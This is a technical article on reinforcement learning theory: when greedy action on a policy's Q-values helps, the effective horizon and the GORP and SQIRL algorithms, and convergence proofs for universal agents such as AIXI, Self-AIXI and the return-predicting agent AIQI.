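Policy improvement guarantees that acting greedily on a policy's exact Q-values does at least as well as the policy itself. This is the main reason to expect a predictor trained on poor play to help an agent act well, but it doesn't determine how much better the agent will do. One greedy step from random play can give an optimal policy, while in other cases even unlimited data from the same poor policy are not enough to act well.

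### Why a greedy step never makes things worse

Take an episode with a fixed number of steps, and let returns count every reward up to its end. Write $V^\pi(h)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ from history $h$ onwards. This is an average of the Q-values $Q^\pi(h,a)$, weighted by how often $\pi$ picks each action, and an average can't exceed its largest term:

$$\max_a Q^\pi(h,a) \ge V^\pi(h).$$

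Let $\pi'$ be the policy that always takes the action with the highest $Q^\pi$. At the last step only the immediate reward matters, so $\pi'$ is optimal there and does at least as well as $\pi$. One step earlier, $\max_a Q^\pi(h,a)$ is the expected return if $\pi'$ chooses the current action and $\pi$ plays the last step. Since $\pi'$ plays the last step at least as well as $\pi$, its expected return is at least $\max_a Q^\pi(h,a)$, which is at least $V^\pi(h)$. The same argument applies to each earlier step, back to the first.

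After one round, $\pi'$ is optimal at the last step, because no later behaviour affects the Q-values there. If the agent then learns the exact Q-values of $\pi'$ and acts greedily on them, it is optimal at the last two steps. Each further round adds at least one more step, so an episode of $T$ steps needs at most $T$ rounds.

The proof relies on every prediction counting rewards up to the same end point. If the horizon is short and moves forward with the agent, greedy choices can reduce reward. Suppose a machine gives a reward of 1 when the agent presses a button, then gives nothing for one step while it recovers. Waiting gives 0.1 and leaves the machine ready. A policy that presses whenever the machine is ready earns 0.5 per step on average. With a horizon of 2, that policy's Q-value is 1 for pressing and 1.1 for waiting once and then pressing. The greedy agent faces this same comparison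 at every step, so it always waits and earns 0.1 per step. Discounting over a long enough horizon removes the problem, and Kim and Lee set AIQI's horizon to the discount horizon.

### An example that needs two rounds

An agent chooses one of four actions at each of three steps. Choosing action 1 every time earns a reward of 1. Starting with any other action earns 0.3, regardless of what the agent does next. Starting with action 1 and later choosing a different action earns 0.

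Under random play, an agent that starts with action 1 completes the sequence with probability $1/4 \times 1/4 = 1/16$, so the exact Q-value of action 1 is 0.0625. The greedy choice is therefore one of the other three actions. But the greedy policy would complete the sequence if it started with action 1. After the agent takes action 1 once, taking it again is worth 1/4 and the alternatives are worth 0. After it takes action 1 twice, taking it a third time is worth 1.

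| Policy that the predictor evaluates | Start with action 1 | Start with another action | Greedy first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0.0625 | 0.3 | another action |
| Greedy policy from round one | 1 | 0.3 | action 1 |

Round one raises the agent's return from about 0.24, the average of random play, to 0.3. Round two raises it to 1.

Both rounds depend on coverage. Random play earns the reward of 1 in one episode out of 64, so a log of 100 episodes has a 21 per cent chance of not containing it. Such a log gives the predictor no evidence that action 1 is better at the later steps. Round two then needs episodes in which the improved policy starts with action 1. As in Monte Carlo control, these come only from random picks. With 10 per cent random picks, one episode in 40 starts with action 1, and the new labels average 0.86.

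### Learning for ever from another policy's data

Kim and Lee use the same pattern to prove a limit on their own agent, AIQI. In their setting, an agent watches a history produced by a fixed policy and must learn from it how to act optimally. The agent is self-optimizing if, as this history grows, the return it could earn by taking over approaches the best attainable return. AIXI, a theoretical agent that learns a model of its environment and plans with it, is self-optimizing whenever any agent can be. Kim and Lee prove that this isn't true of AIQI, even when its predictor can learn the returns of the observed policy perfectly.

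In their environment, an episode lasts $H$ steps. The reward is 1 if the agent takes action 1 at every step, a smaller amount $\delta$ if it starts with another action, and 0 if it starts with action 1 but later takes another action. With three steps and a suitable tolerance for error, their formula gives $\delta = 0.3$, as in the example above. The observed policy picks its first action at random. If it starts with action 1, it completes the sequence with probability $\delta/2$, which is 15 per cent here.

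Ignoring discounting, the predicted return of action 1 therefore converges to 0.15, and that of every other action to 0.3. From some point on, AIQI would start every episode with a wrong action, except when it picked action 1 at random.

AIQI fails here because its labels average over everything the observed policy did after action 1, including the 85 per cent of cases in which it gave up the reward. Poor coverage is not the cause, since a long log contains many examples of optimal play. With four actions, the observed policy earns the full reward in nearly 4 per cent of its episodes. An agent that copied the best episodes would succeed, and so would one that learned the rules of the environment and planned.

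The failure also requires a log that contains none of AIQI's own choices. When AIQI collects its own history, its better play at later steps raises the labels for action 1. Kim and Lee prove that, under certain assumptions, AIQI then becomes nearly optimal.

### How often is one greedy step enough?

The uniform random policy is far from optimal. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) measured how often acting greedily on its Q-values is still optimal. They built BRIDGE, a dataset of 155 deterministic environments: 67 Atari games, 55 levels from Procgen (a set of computer-generated video games) and 33 small grid worlds. They listed every state of each environment, up to tens of millions, and recorded what each action does there, which let them calculate the random policy's Q-values exactly. To keep this feasible,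 they cut some episodes short, limiting the longest to 200 steps.

One greedy step was optimal in 104 of the 155 environments. Laidlaw and colleagues compared this with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a popular reinforcement learning algorithm that uses neural networks. They gave PPO five million steps to find an optimal policy in each environment.

| | PPO succeeds | PPO fails |
|---|---|---|
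| One greedy step from random play is optimal | 80 | 24 |
| One greedy step is not optimal | 15 | 36 |

PPO succeeded in 77 per cent of the environments where one greedy step is enough and in 29 per cent of the others. Laidlaw and colleagues found it remarkable that modern algorithms "seem to boil down to not much more than acting greedily" on these Q-values. The table shows only that PPO tends to succeed in environments where one greedy step is enough, and it may do so without acting greedily on these Q-values.

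The Q-values of a random policy can identify the best action in some environments. Chen and Paternain (2024), in *Random Policy Enables In-Context Reinforcement Learning within Trust Horizons*, consider a grid world with a single rewarded goal. An agent that moves at random tends to reach the goal sooner from a nearby square than from a distant one. With discounting, the action that leads towards the goal therefore has the highest Q-value under random play as well as under optimal play. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves a similar result for decision trees in which every path ends in either a fixed reward or no reward.

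With a second reward, the greedy choice can differ from the best one. Chen and Paternain note that the outcome then depends on the sizes of the rewards and on the discount factor. Suppose five squares lie in a row, with a reward of 0.6 on the leftmost and 1 on the rightmost, and the episode ends when the agent reaches either. The agent stands next to the 0.6 and discounts by 0.9 per step. Walking straight to the larger reward takes three steps and is worth $0.9^2 = 0.81$, so the agent should go right. Under random play, going right is worth only 0.54, because the agent often wanders back or takes a long time, so the greedy choice is to go left. Without discounting, going right is worth 0.8 even under random play, and the greedy choice is correct.

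The method fails in the three-step example for a related reason. Action 1 leads to a large reward that takes skill to collect, while the other actions lead to a smaller one that takes none. Random play often misses the large reward, so its returns understate the value of action 1.

Chen and Paternain use random play to create training labels. To label a state, their method tries every action there, continues at random for a limited number of steps, and records the action with the highest return. A transformer then learns to predict these labels from a sample of experience, so that it can act in new environments without further training. On five benchmarks (two sets of slot-machine problems and three navigation tasks), it outperformed the best competing method by an average of 236 per cent when it learned from a fixed sample and by 135 per cent when it gathered its own. The competing methods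 were also trained on random data, although they were designed for data from well-trained or optimal policies. The comparison therefore shows that the labels are useful when no good policy is available, but it does not show that random play is as useful as expert play.

### GORP and the effective horizon

In 24 of the BRIDGE environments, random play ranks the actions correctly and PPO still fails. A correct ranking is of little use if an agent can't detect it from a reasonable number of episodes. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore wanted a measure that also counts the cost of estimating the Q-values. They based it on a simple algorithm, GORP (Greedy Over Random Policy), which settles on one action at a time:

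1. For every possible sequence of the next $k$ actions, run $m$ episodes. Each episode replays the actions chosen so far, plays the sequence and then acts at random until the end.
2. Average the returns of the $m$ episodes for each sequence.
3. Keep the first action of the sequence with the highest average, and move on to the next step.

With $k = 1$, this is the basic recipe, except that it uses a plain average instead of a trained predictor. Programs for backgammon and Go had long evaluated moves by playing games out in simulation. GORP evaluates actions the same way, but in the environment itself. It has to restart the episode many times and return to the same situation by repeating the same actions, which works because the environments are deterministic.

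With $A$ actions and episodes of $T$ steps, GORP tries $A^k$ sequences at each of $T$ steps and runs $m$ episodes of length $T$ for each. The total is $T^2 A^k m$ steps, which equals $T^2 A^{k + \log_A m}$. Laidlaw and colleagues define the effective horizon as the smallest exponent that works,

$$H_{\text{eff}} = \min_k \left(k + \log_A m_k\right),$$

where $m_k$ is the smallest $m$ that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. If no number of episodes is enough at a given $k$, then $m_k$ is infinite. GORP therefore needs $T^2 A^{H_{\text{eff}}}$ steps at its best setting. For comparison, any algorithm needs about $T A^T/2$ steps in the worst deterministic environment, where only one sequence of actions earns a reward and the agent may have to try half of them.

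In the three-step example, looking one action ahead means comparing 1/16 with 0.3, and looking two ahead means comparing 1/4 with 0.3. Both comparisons lead to the wrong action. Only $k = 3$ works. One episode per sequence is then enough, so the effective horizon is 3, the full length of the episode. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that similar environments exist for every episode length and any number of actions.

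Policy improvement needed only two rounds in the same example, because the first round corrected both later steps at once. Looking $k$ steps ahead, by contrast, corrects only the next $k-1$ choices and leaves the rest random. But those two rounds used exact Q-values. In a longer version of the example, random play would almost never complete the sequence, so an agent that had to estimate the Q-values would need a very large log.

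If the alternative to action 1 gives a reward of 0.05 instead of 0.3, random play ranks the first actions correctly, because action 1's expected return under random play is 0.0625. GORP still needs 12 episodes per action for an even chance of success at $k = 1$, so the effective horizon is $1 + \log_4 12$, or about 2.8, only slightly less than before.

Laidlaw and colleagues also show how the number of episodes depends on the size of the difference between actions. For environments without negative rewards, and ignoring logarithmic terms,

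$$H_{\text{eff}} \lesssim k + \max \log_A \frac{Q^k\, V^*}{(\Delta^k)^2}.$$

Here $Q^k$ is the Q-value after looking $k$ steps ahead, $V^*$ is the best attainable return, and $\Delta^k$ is the gap between the best action and the next best. The maximum is over the situations that an optimal policy can reach. Halving the gap quadruples the number of episodes needed, as is usual when estimating a difference from noisy samples.

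The effective horizon is short when rewards are frequent. If every correct action earns a reward of 1 and every mistake earns nothing, the effective horizon is roughly $1 + \log_A T$, which grows very slowly with the episode length $T$. It stays the same if the environment gives all these rewards at the end, because random play runs to the end of the episode and still collects them. An earlier measure, the effective planning window, ignores rewards beyond a certain number of steps, so the delayed version would be a worst case under that measure.

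The first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, which has three actions, have an effective horizon of at most 10.2. The worst-case formula estimates that about $10^{25}$ steps are needed to learn, whereas the formula with the effective horizon estimates about 180 million. PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million, so the second estimate is much closer but still more than a hundred times too high.

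### Does the effective horizon predict success?

Laidlaw and colleagues tested five formulas for the number of steps needed against the actual results of PPO and DQN on BRIDGE. They measured how well each formula ranked the environments that the algorithm solved, by what factor it was typically wrong, and how accurately it predicted whether the algorithm would succeed within five million steps. The table gives the results for PPO.

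| Basis of the formula | Rank correlation | Typical error factor | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.24 | 72 billion | 63% |
| Steps until random play has tried everything | 0.35 | 6.3 million | 72% |
| Effective planning window | 0.69 | 110,000 | 75% |
| Number of states and actions | 0.26 | 20 | 67% |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 31 | 86% |

PPO solved 95 of the 155 environments, so always predicting success would be right 61 per cent of the time. Predictions based on the effective horizon are right much more often, and its rank correlation with PPO is slightly higher than the correlation of 0.77 between PPO and DQN. The formula based on the number of states and actions has a smaller typical error but is nearly useless for telling easy environments from hard ones.

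For DQN the advantage is smaller. The effective horizon still has the highest rank correlation, 0.74, but its accuracy of 86 per cent is only one percentage point above that of two older formulas. For each formula, Laidlaw and colleagues chose the cut-off between predicted success and failure that worked best on these same environments, so the accuracies would probably be somewhat lower on new ones.

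A good measure of difficulty should also predict the effect of changing the task. Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 versions of the grid worlds using reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards without changing the optimal policy. The correlation between the effective horizon's predicted change in the number of steps and the actual change was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. For the effective planning window, it was 0.20 for PPO and 0.70 for DQN. Laidlaw and colleagues also started PPO from policies trained on human play or in similar environments. The effective horizon can account for this because GORP can finish its episodes with any policy instead of a random one, and they report that the effective horizon predicted the effect accurately.

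Computing the effective horizon requires a complete list of an environment's states, which is available only for small environments. On seven full-length Atari games, Laidlaw and colleagues could therefore only compare the algorithms' scores. GORP beat both PPO and DQN in two games and at least one of them in three more. It did this without a neural network, which is less surprising given that in a deterministic game it only has to memorise one good sequence of actions. The effective horizon also doesn't account for generalization, in which an agent applies what it has learned in some states to similar ones, and this is much of the reason for using neural networks.

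*Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (2025) connects the effective horizon to policies that come from conditioning a model of behaviour on a goal, much as the Decision Transformer conditions on a return. Small deterministic environments with a long effective horizon often had policies with a high degree of a structural flaw the paper calls "incoherence". The paper suggests that deep reinforcement learning algorithms approximate policies conditioned in this way, which would help to explain why the algorithms fail when random play is misleading. This independently supports the effective horizon as a measure, but the environments were much simpler than those in BRIDGE.

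### Environments with chance

GORP fails when the same actions can lead to different states. It can't return to a state to try another action, and no fixed sequence of actions is right for every outcome. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) solves this by replacing GORP's averages with regression. Its algorithm, SQIRL (shallow Q-iteration via reinforcement learning), learns a policy for one step of the episode at a time.

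To learn the policy for step $i$, SQIRL collects $m$ episodes in which it follows the policies already learned for earlier steps, then acts at random from step $i$ onwards. If $k = 1$, it fits a predictor to the observed returns from step $i$ onwards and permanently sets the policy for that step to choose the action with the highest predicted return. If $k$ is larger, it first fits a predictor to the returns of random play from step $i+k-1$ onwards, then works back to step $i$ by bootstrapping, training each earlier predictor on the reward plus the highest prediction at the next step.

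This order avoids the problem Barto and Dietterich raised, that the distribution of situations shifts. When SQIRL collects data for step $i$, it follows fixed policies for the earlier steps and then acts randomly. All $m$ episodes therefore come from one distribution, and each fit is an ordinary regression problem. With $k = 1$, SQIRL solves $T$ such problems, each followed by an argmax.

The analysis can then assume a regression oracle, a routine that predicts accurately on new data from the distribution it was trained on. Its average squared error must shrink roughly in proportion to $1/m$, and each round of bootstrapping may multiply the typical error by at most a factor $\alpha$. With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that SQIRL comes within $\epsilon$ of the best return, with high probability, after at most

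$$\tilde{O}\left(\frac{k\,T^3\,\alpha^{2(k-1)}\,D}{\epsilon}\cdot\frac{A^k}{\Delta_k^2}\right)$$

steps, where $\tilde{O}$ hides constant and logarithmic factors. $D$ reflects how many examples the regression needs, and $\Delta_k$ is the smallest gap between the best and next-best action in any situation. The last fraction equals $A^{\bar H_k}$ with $\bar H_k = k + \log_A(1/\Delta_k^2)$, and the lowest value of $\bar H_k$ over all $k$ is the stochastic effective horizon.

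The guarantee applies only if looking $k$ steps ahead from random play gives an optimal policy. The three-step example again requires $k = 3$, so even a perfect regression oracle doesn't help an agent that looks only one step ahead. When the condition holds for a small $k$, the agent can explore randomly and doesn't need a strategy for seeking out unfamiliar situations.

To test this, Laidlaw and colleagues modified the BRIDGE environments so that each step had a 25 per cent chance of repeating the agent's previous action instead of taking the one it had just chosen. In more than half of these environments, acting greedily on the exact Q-values of the random policy still got at least 95 per cent of the way from the lowest possible return to the optimal return. They then ran four algorithms for five million steps in each environment and counted how often each reached the optimal return.

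| Algorithm | Environments solved (of 155) |
|---|---|
| PPO | 96 |
| DQN | 76 |
| SQIRL | 69 |
| GORP | 26 |

GORP did poorly, which confirms that a memorised sequence of actions no longer works in most of these environments. SQIRL solved 85 per cent of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and none that both failed on. In the environments that both algorithms in a pair solved, the numbers of steps they needed had a rank correlation of 0.83 for SQIRL and PPO, 0.56 for SQIRL and DQN, and 0.48 for PPO and DQN. On six full-length Atari games, SQIRL scored higher than both PPO and DQN in three and lower than both in two.

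SQIRL had an advantage in these tests because Laidlaw and colleagues tuned it more than PPO and DQN, which they tuned only slightly. For every BRIDGE environment, they tried each $k$ from 1 to 5 and searched for the smallest $m$ that worked. They present SQIRL as a tool for understanding deep reinforcement learning and don't claim that it is as practical as PPO or DQN. SQIRL still failed to solve some environments that PPO or DQN could. Its limit of five steps of lookahead may explain some of these failures. PPO and DQN also keep collecting data with their improved policies, so later predictions can reflect better play, as in the second round of the three-step example.

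## Can an agent that predicts its own reward become optimal in any environment?

SQIRL's guarantee covers environments that restart after every episode and in which a few steps of lookahead from random play are enough. Kim and Lee prove a guarantee for AIQI that needs neither condition. The environment may depend on the entire history and may never restart or repeat a situation. If the agent keeps predicting the returns of its own changing policy and acting on those predictions, it eventually comes within a chosen distance of optimal behaviour. The proof assumes that one of the agent's hypotheses correctly describes its own future returns, and it does not bound how long this takes.

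### AIXI

The theory of universal agents asks how an agent should act if it has unlimited computing power but knows almost nothing about its environment. The best-known answer is Marcus Hutter's AIXI. It starts from a large class of possible environments, such as all those that a computer program could generate. Each environment $\nu$ has a prior weight $w(\nu)$, usually larger for simpler programs. AIXI's prediction for the next observation and reward, together written $e$, is the weighted average

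$$\xi(e \mid h, a) = \sum_\nu w(\nu \mid h)\, \nu(e \mid h, a).$$

After each step, Bayes' rule raises the weights of the environments that assigned a high probability to what happened. If two environments have equal weights and assigned probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the latest observation, their new weights are 0.9 and 0.1. AIXI then considers every possible sequence of future actions and observations, and takes the first action of the plan with the highest expected return under $\xi$. Nobody can run AIXI, because neither the average over all programs nor the exhaustive search is computable in practice.

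AIXI is Bayes-optimal by construction: no policy has a higher expected return, averaged over environments with its prior weights. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (Hutter, 2002) proves that AIXI is also self-optimizing whenever any agent can be. But *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* notes that no universal agent can be self-optimizing in general. Suppose an agent must go through one of two doors, which then locks forever. One room gives a reward of 1 at every step, the other gives nothing, and the agent has no way to tell which is which beforehand. No policy, including AIXI's, can make the right choice in both versions of this environment.

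### Self-AIXI

In *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023) replaced AIXI's planning with prediction. Their agent, Self-AIXI, keeps AIXI's mixture of environments, $\xi$, and adds a mixture of policies, $\zeta$, which predicts the agent's own future actions. For each action, it uses $\xi$ to estimate the expected return if it takes that action now and later behaves as $\zeta$ predicts. It then takes the action with the highest estimate. By these estimates, the chosen action is at least as good as the behaviour that $\zeta$ predicted. The action also becomes new data for $\zeta$, so later estimates assume slightly better behaviour. Catt and colleagues wanted a theoretical account of programs such as MuZero, which search for good moves and then train a network to predict what the search found.

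Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected return approaches AIXI's if the class of policies includes Self-AIXI and the agent is "sensible off-policy". The second condition concerns the gap between the best attainable expected return and the agent's own. On average, the gap after the action that makes it largest in each history must be less than $1/\gamma$ times the gap after the action the agent actually takes. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it can be at most about 11 per cent larger. They conjecture that this condition holds except in exotic classes of environments.

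Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, objects that they give no example of a policy class that includes Self-AIXI, and that being sensible off-policy "essentially assumes the conclusion". He describes an agent that wants to get from one island to another. It can stay, or jump into the water and then either swim or sink. Say the return is 0.3 for staying, 1 for swimming and 0 for sinking. The best plan is to jump and swim, but Self-AIXI doesn't plan, and it has never observed itself in the water. If $\zeta$ gives swimming a probability below 0.3, then the predicted return of jumping is below that of staying. The agent stays on the island and never finds out that it would have swum.

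Wyeth tried to prove convergence from the clearer assumption that the agent is nearly certain it will keep maximising predicted returns. He later marked his theorem as broken, because an agent's predictions for actions it doesn't take can be too low. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) then showed that the problem is real. For any fixed number of planning steps, including Self-AIXI's single step, it constructs a computable environment in which the agent never converges to an optimal planner. As part of the construction, the paper also chooses the programming language, which determines which programs count as simple and therefore which environments and policies have high prior weights. With an unfavourable choice of language, Self-AIXI does not converge to AIXI.

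### How AIQI predicts its own returns

AIQI has neither a mixture of environments nor a mixture of policies. Its hypotheses are return-predictors. AIQI first rounds each $H$-step return down to a grid with $M$ levels,

$$z_t = \frac{\lfloor M R_{t,H} \rfloor}{M},$$

so that with $M = 1000$ a return of 0.73468 becomes 0.734. Rounding keeps the number of possible labels finite under every discounting scheme that Kim and Lee consider.

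AIQI weights its hypotheses just as AIXI weights environments. When the agent learns the return $z$ that followed action $a$ at history $h$, the weight of hypothesis $\phi$ changes from $\omega(\phi)$ to

$$\omega(\phi)\,\frac{\phi(z \mid h, a)}{\psi(z \mid h, a)},$$

where $\psi$ is the weighted average of all the hypotheses' predictions. A hypothesis gains weight when it gave the observed return a higher probability than the average did.

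A standard sequence predictor requires every earlier outcome before it predicts the next one. But with $H = 3$, an agent has to predict the return at step 20 before the returns at steps 18 and 19 are available.

Kim and Lee solve this by inserting a return into the sequence only once every $N$ steps, with $N$ at least as large as $H$. With $N = 5$, the predictor for step 20 uses the returns from steps 5, 10 and 15. The return at step 15 ends with the reward at step 17, so it is available before step 20. The predictor for step 21 uses a different sequence, the returns from steps 1, 6, 11 and 16. AIQI therefore keeps $N$ separate mixtures and uses them in turn. Each conditions on the whole history of actions, observations and rewards, but updates its weights on only one return in $N$.

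To act, AIQI computes the mean of the predicted distribution for every action,

$$\hat Q(h, a) = \sum_z z\, \psi(z \mid h, a),$$

and makes the greedy choice, except for random picks at a fixed exploration rate $\tau$.

Kim and Lee presented AIQI at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in August 2026. They call it the first agent with a guarantee this general that doesn't learn a model of its environment. Catt and colleagues had already listed Compress and Control as Bayes-optimal without an environment model, but that is more than Veness and colleagues proved, because their proof doesn't cover control.

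### From accurate predictions to good actions

If a policy already chooses an action with the highest of its Q-values at every history, a greedy step can't improve it. In an episode of fixed length, such a policy is optimal, by the same backward argument that proves policy improvement. Kim and Lee have to show that AIQI approaches this condition even though its behaviour keeps changing, which also changes the returns it has to predict.

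AIQI's whole learning process can be treated as a single policy. Its actions depend on its predictions, which depend only on the history, so the rule that maps histories to action probabilities never changes, even though the agent behaves differently as the history grows. This rule has a true distribution of returns, $\phi^*$, which already reflects everything AIQI will learn later. Predicting from the full history therefore gives a fixed target and avoids the shifting labels that Barto and Dietterich describe, which would arise if the predictor used only the current situation.

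If $\phi^*$ is among the hypotheses with prior weight $\omega^*$, the mixture gives every sequence of returns at least $\omega^*$ times its true probability. A theorem that Blackwell and Dubins published in 1962 then implies that, with probability 1, the mixture's probabilities for all future events converge to the true ones along the history the agent actually experiences.

We can infer little from this alone about actions the agent has stopped taking, which is how Self-AIXI can get stuck on its island. AIQI's random picks give every action a probability of at least $\tau$ divided by the number of actions, so a large error about any short sequence of actions would noticeably increase the overall error. The bound weakens with each further step because longer sequences are less likely to occur by chance.

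This part of the proof also explains why $N$ has to be larger than $H$. Suppose we want to know at step $t$ how AIQI would predict at a later step $m$. The last return added to the mixture for step $m$ is the one from step $m - N$, which the agent knows after step $m - N + H - 1$. This is before step $t$ only if $m$ is at most $t + N - H$, so the proof can use predictions at most $N - H$ steps ahead.

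Accurate predictions make the greedy choice nearly the best one by the agent's own Q-values. Kim and Lee measure what is still missing with the one-step gap,

$$\delta_1(h) = \max_a Q^\pi(h, a) - V^\pi(h),$$

where $\pi$ is AIQI's policy. For the histories that the proof considers, the average gap is at most twice the sum of the prediction error, the rounding error $1/M$ and the remainder $\eta$ that the horizon cuts off, plus $2\tau$ for random picks. The errors count twice because AIQI can underestimate the best action and overestimate the one it takes.

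What matters in the end is the gap to the best attainable expected return, $\delta_\infty(h) = V^*(h) - V^\pi(h)$. Imagine two agents that take the same action now, after which one plays optimally and the other follows $\pi$. Their immediate rewards have the same expected value, so their returns differ only by the discounted gap at the next history, $h'$. This gives

$$\delta_\infty(h) \le \delta_1(h) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\delta_\infty(h')\right],$$

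where $h'$ follows the action for which the difference is largest. Applying the same inequality to $h'$ and its successors, for $L = N - H + 1$ steps in all, gives

$$\delta_\infty(h_t) \le \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} \gamma^l\, \mathbb{E}\left[\delta_1(h_{t+l})\right] + \gamma^L.$$

The last term is small for large $L$, so if all the one-step gaps are small, the policy is close to optimal.

In the three-step example, a policy could start with one of the other actions, for a reward of 0.3, but play at random if it ever started with action 1. Its one-step gap at the start is zero, since action 1 has a Q-value of only 0.0625. After one use of action 1, the best Q-value is 0.25 and the policy's expected return is 0.0625, so the gap is 0.1875. After two uses, the gap is $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$. Without discounting, these gaps add up to 0.9375, which is more than the 0.7 by which the policy falls short of the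 optimum. AIQI's one-step gaps become small at all three histories, including the two it rarely visits, so it can't settle on this policy. This argument covers only histories that AIQI itself produces, so it is consistent with AIQI's failure on another policy's log.

### The theorem in numbers

For any tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$, Kim and Lee give settings that make the gap $\delta_\infty$ eventually fall to $\varepsilon$ or less and stay there, with probability 1. A tolerance of 0.1 is a tenth of the full range of returns.

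| Setting | Condition | $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.9$ | $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration rate $\tau$ | at most $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/10$ | at most 0.001 | at most 0.0001 |
| Return levels $M$ | at least $10/(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))$ | at least 1,000 | at least 10,000 |
| Horizon $H$ | smallest with $\gamma^H \le \varepsilon(1-\gamma)/10$ | 66 | 917 |
| Number of mixtures $N$ | at least $H + \log_\gamma(\varepsilon/5)$ | at least 104 | at least 1,307 |

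The proof divides the tolerance into five equal parts, each 0.02 when $\varepsilon = 0.1$. They cover the remaining prediction error, the rounding of returns, the rewards beyond the horizon, the random picks and the final term $\gamma^L$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, random picks add at most $2\tau = 0.002$ to each one-step gap, and the discount weights sum to at most 10, so they contribute at most 0.02 in total.

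In one respect, this guarantee is stronger than any AIXI offers. Kim and Lee cite a proof by Lattimore and Hutter that no deterministic policy, including AIXI, can meet the same standard in general environments for any tolerance below 1/4. AIXI explores only when it expects exploring to increase its reward, and it may stop too early, whereas AIQI never stops exploring. However, AIXI is Bayes-optimal from its first step. AIQI only approaches Bayes-optimality, in that its expected return under AIXI's mixture $\xi$ comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible as its history grows.

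Kim and Lee can also use this method of proof to show that Self-AIXI becomes nearly optimal if it picks a random action with probability $\tau$, without assuming that it is sensible off-policy. On Wyeth's island, such an agent occasionally jumps into the water by chance. It then usually swims, because swimming has the higher predicted return, and $\zeta$ learns from this.

The theorem also applies to each of several AIQI agents in one environment, because each treats the others as part of its surroundings. Eventually none of them can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing only its own policy, a situation game theorists call an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium. This result requires every agent to have a hypothesis that correctly predicts its returns when the others are present.

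### Hypotheses about oneself

All these results assume a grain of truth, which for AIQI means that each of its $N$ mixtures includes $\phi^*$, the true distribution of returns under AIQI's own policy. This assumption is self-referential because the policy depends on which hypotheses the mixtures include, and whether those hypotheses include the truth depends on the policy.

A very large class of hypotheses doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the class consists of all computable return-predictors. The weighted average over this class is not computable. AIQI acts on that average, so its policy is not computable either, and the resulting returns may have a distribution outside the class. Adding that distribution changes the average, which changes the policy and therefore the distribution that the class needs to include.

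Economists first encountered this problem in games. Kalai and Lehrer showed in 1993 that players who learn about each other by Bayes' rule come to predict each other's play if each gives some prior weight to what the others actually do. If every player chooses the best response to their beliefs, those beliefs must include other players who do the same. For a long time, researchers knew of only small classes of strategies with this property, and they proved several impossibility results.

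Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, solve the problem for a class that includes every computable strategy. They use a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about the behaviour of programs, including programs that query the oracle. It avoids contradiction because it may answer at random when the probability in question exactly equals the threshold it is compared with. For example, a program could query the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with a probability above one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong, but if the oracle answers yes half of the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, which is the case where random answers are allowed.

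Kim and Lee apply this to AIQI. They fix a reflective oracle and let the hypotheses be all return-predictors that a program with access to the oracle can compute to any desired precision. If the environment is computable in the same sense, so are AIQI's policy and the resulting distribution of returns, so the hypotheses now include the true distribution. AIQI must be able to choose at random between actions with equal predicted returns, because these ties are exactly where the oracle's answers may be random.

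Wyeth and colleagues use the same device to construct a self-predicting agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. Catt and colleagues had assumed such beliefs in their work on Self-AIXI without giving an example.

This establishes that the assumption is consistent, but not that anyone can build an agent that satisfies it. Wyeth and colleagues show that their constructions are limit-computable, which means a program can produce approximations that converge to the right answer, but it has no general way to tell how close the current one is.

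### What "eventually" leaves out

The theorem does not bound how long the agent takes to become optimal. The prior weight of the true hypothesis $\phi^*$ does limit the total excess prediction loss. If that weight is $2^{-1000}$, a mixture's total loss exceeds that of $\phi^*$ by at most 1,000 bits, however long the agent runs. But this excess can come late, because an environment may behave simply for a million steps and then change, and the agent's predictions can then be wrong again.

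The gap $\delta_\infty$ compares AIQI only with the best policy from the current history onwards, so past mistakes don't count. If a mistake has made any further reward impossible, the gap is zero, because no policy could do better from there.

This matters because AIQI never stops taking occasional random actions. Suppose one of four actions is always fatal. With $\tau = 0.001$, the agent takes it by chance once in 4,000 steps on average, and its chance of surviving 10,000 steps is about 8 per cent. Catt and colleagues chose a weaker standard for Self-AIXI, noting that agents that meet stronger standards of this kind are certain to die. The guarantee is therefore most informative in environments where an agent can recover from any mistake.

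AIXI's Bayes-optimality covers the agent's whole life, including its early mistakes, but depends heavily on the prior. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) examines a measure of intelligence that averages an agent's expected return over all environments in a universal mixture, weighted by the prior. For any AIXI agent, there is another universal mixture under which it scores almost 0 while the best agent scores almost 1. The new mixture puts nearly all its weight on an environment that gives AIXI no reward for its first action. Conversely, every computable policy, even doing nothing, is nearly the most intelligent one under some universal mixture.

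AIQI's guarantee holds for every prior that gives the truth a positive weight, so this objection does not apply in the long run. An unfavourable prior can still delay good behaviour for an arbitrarily long time.

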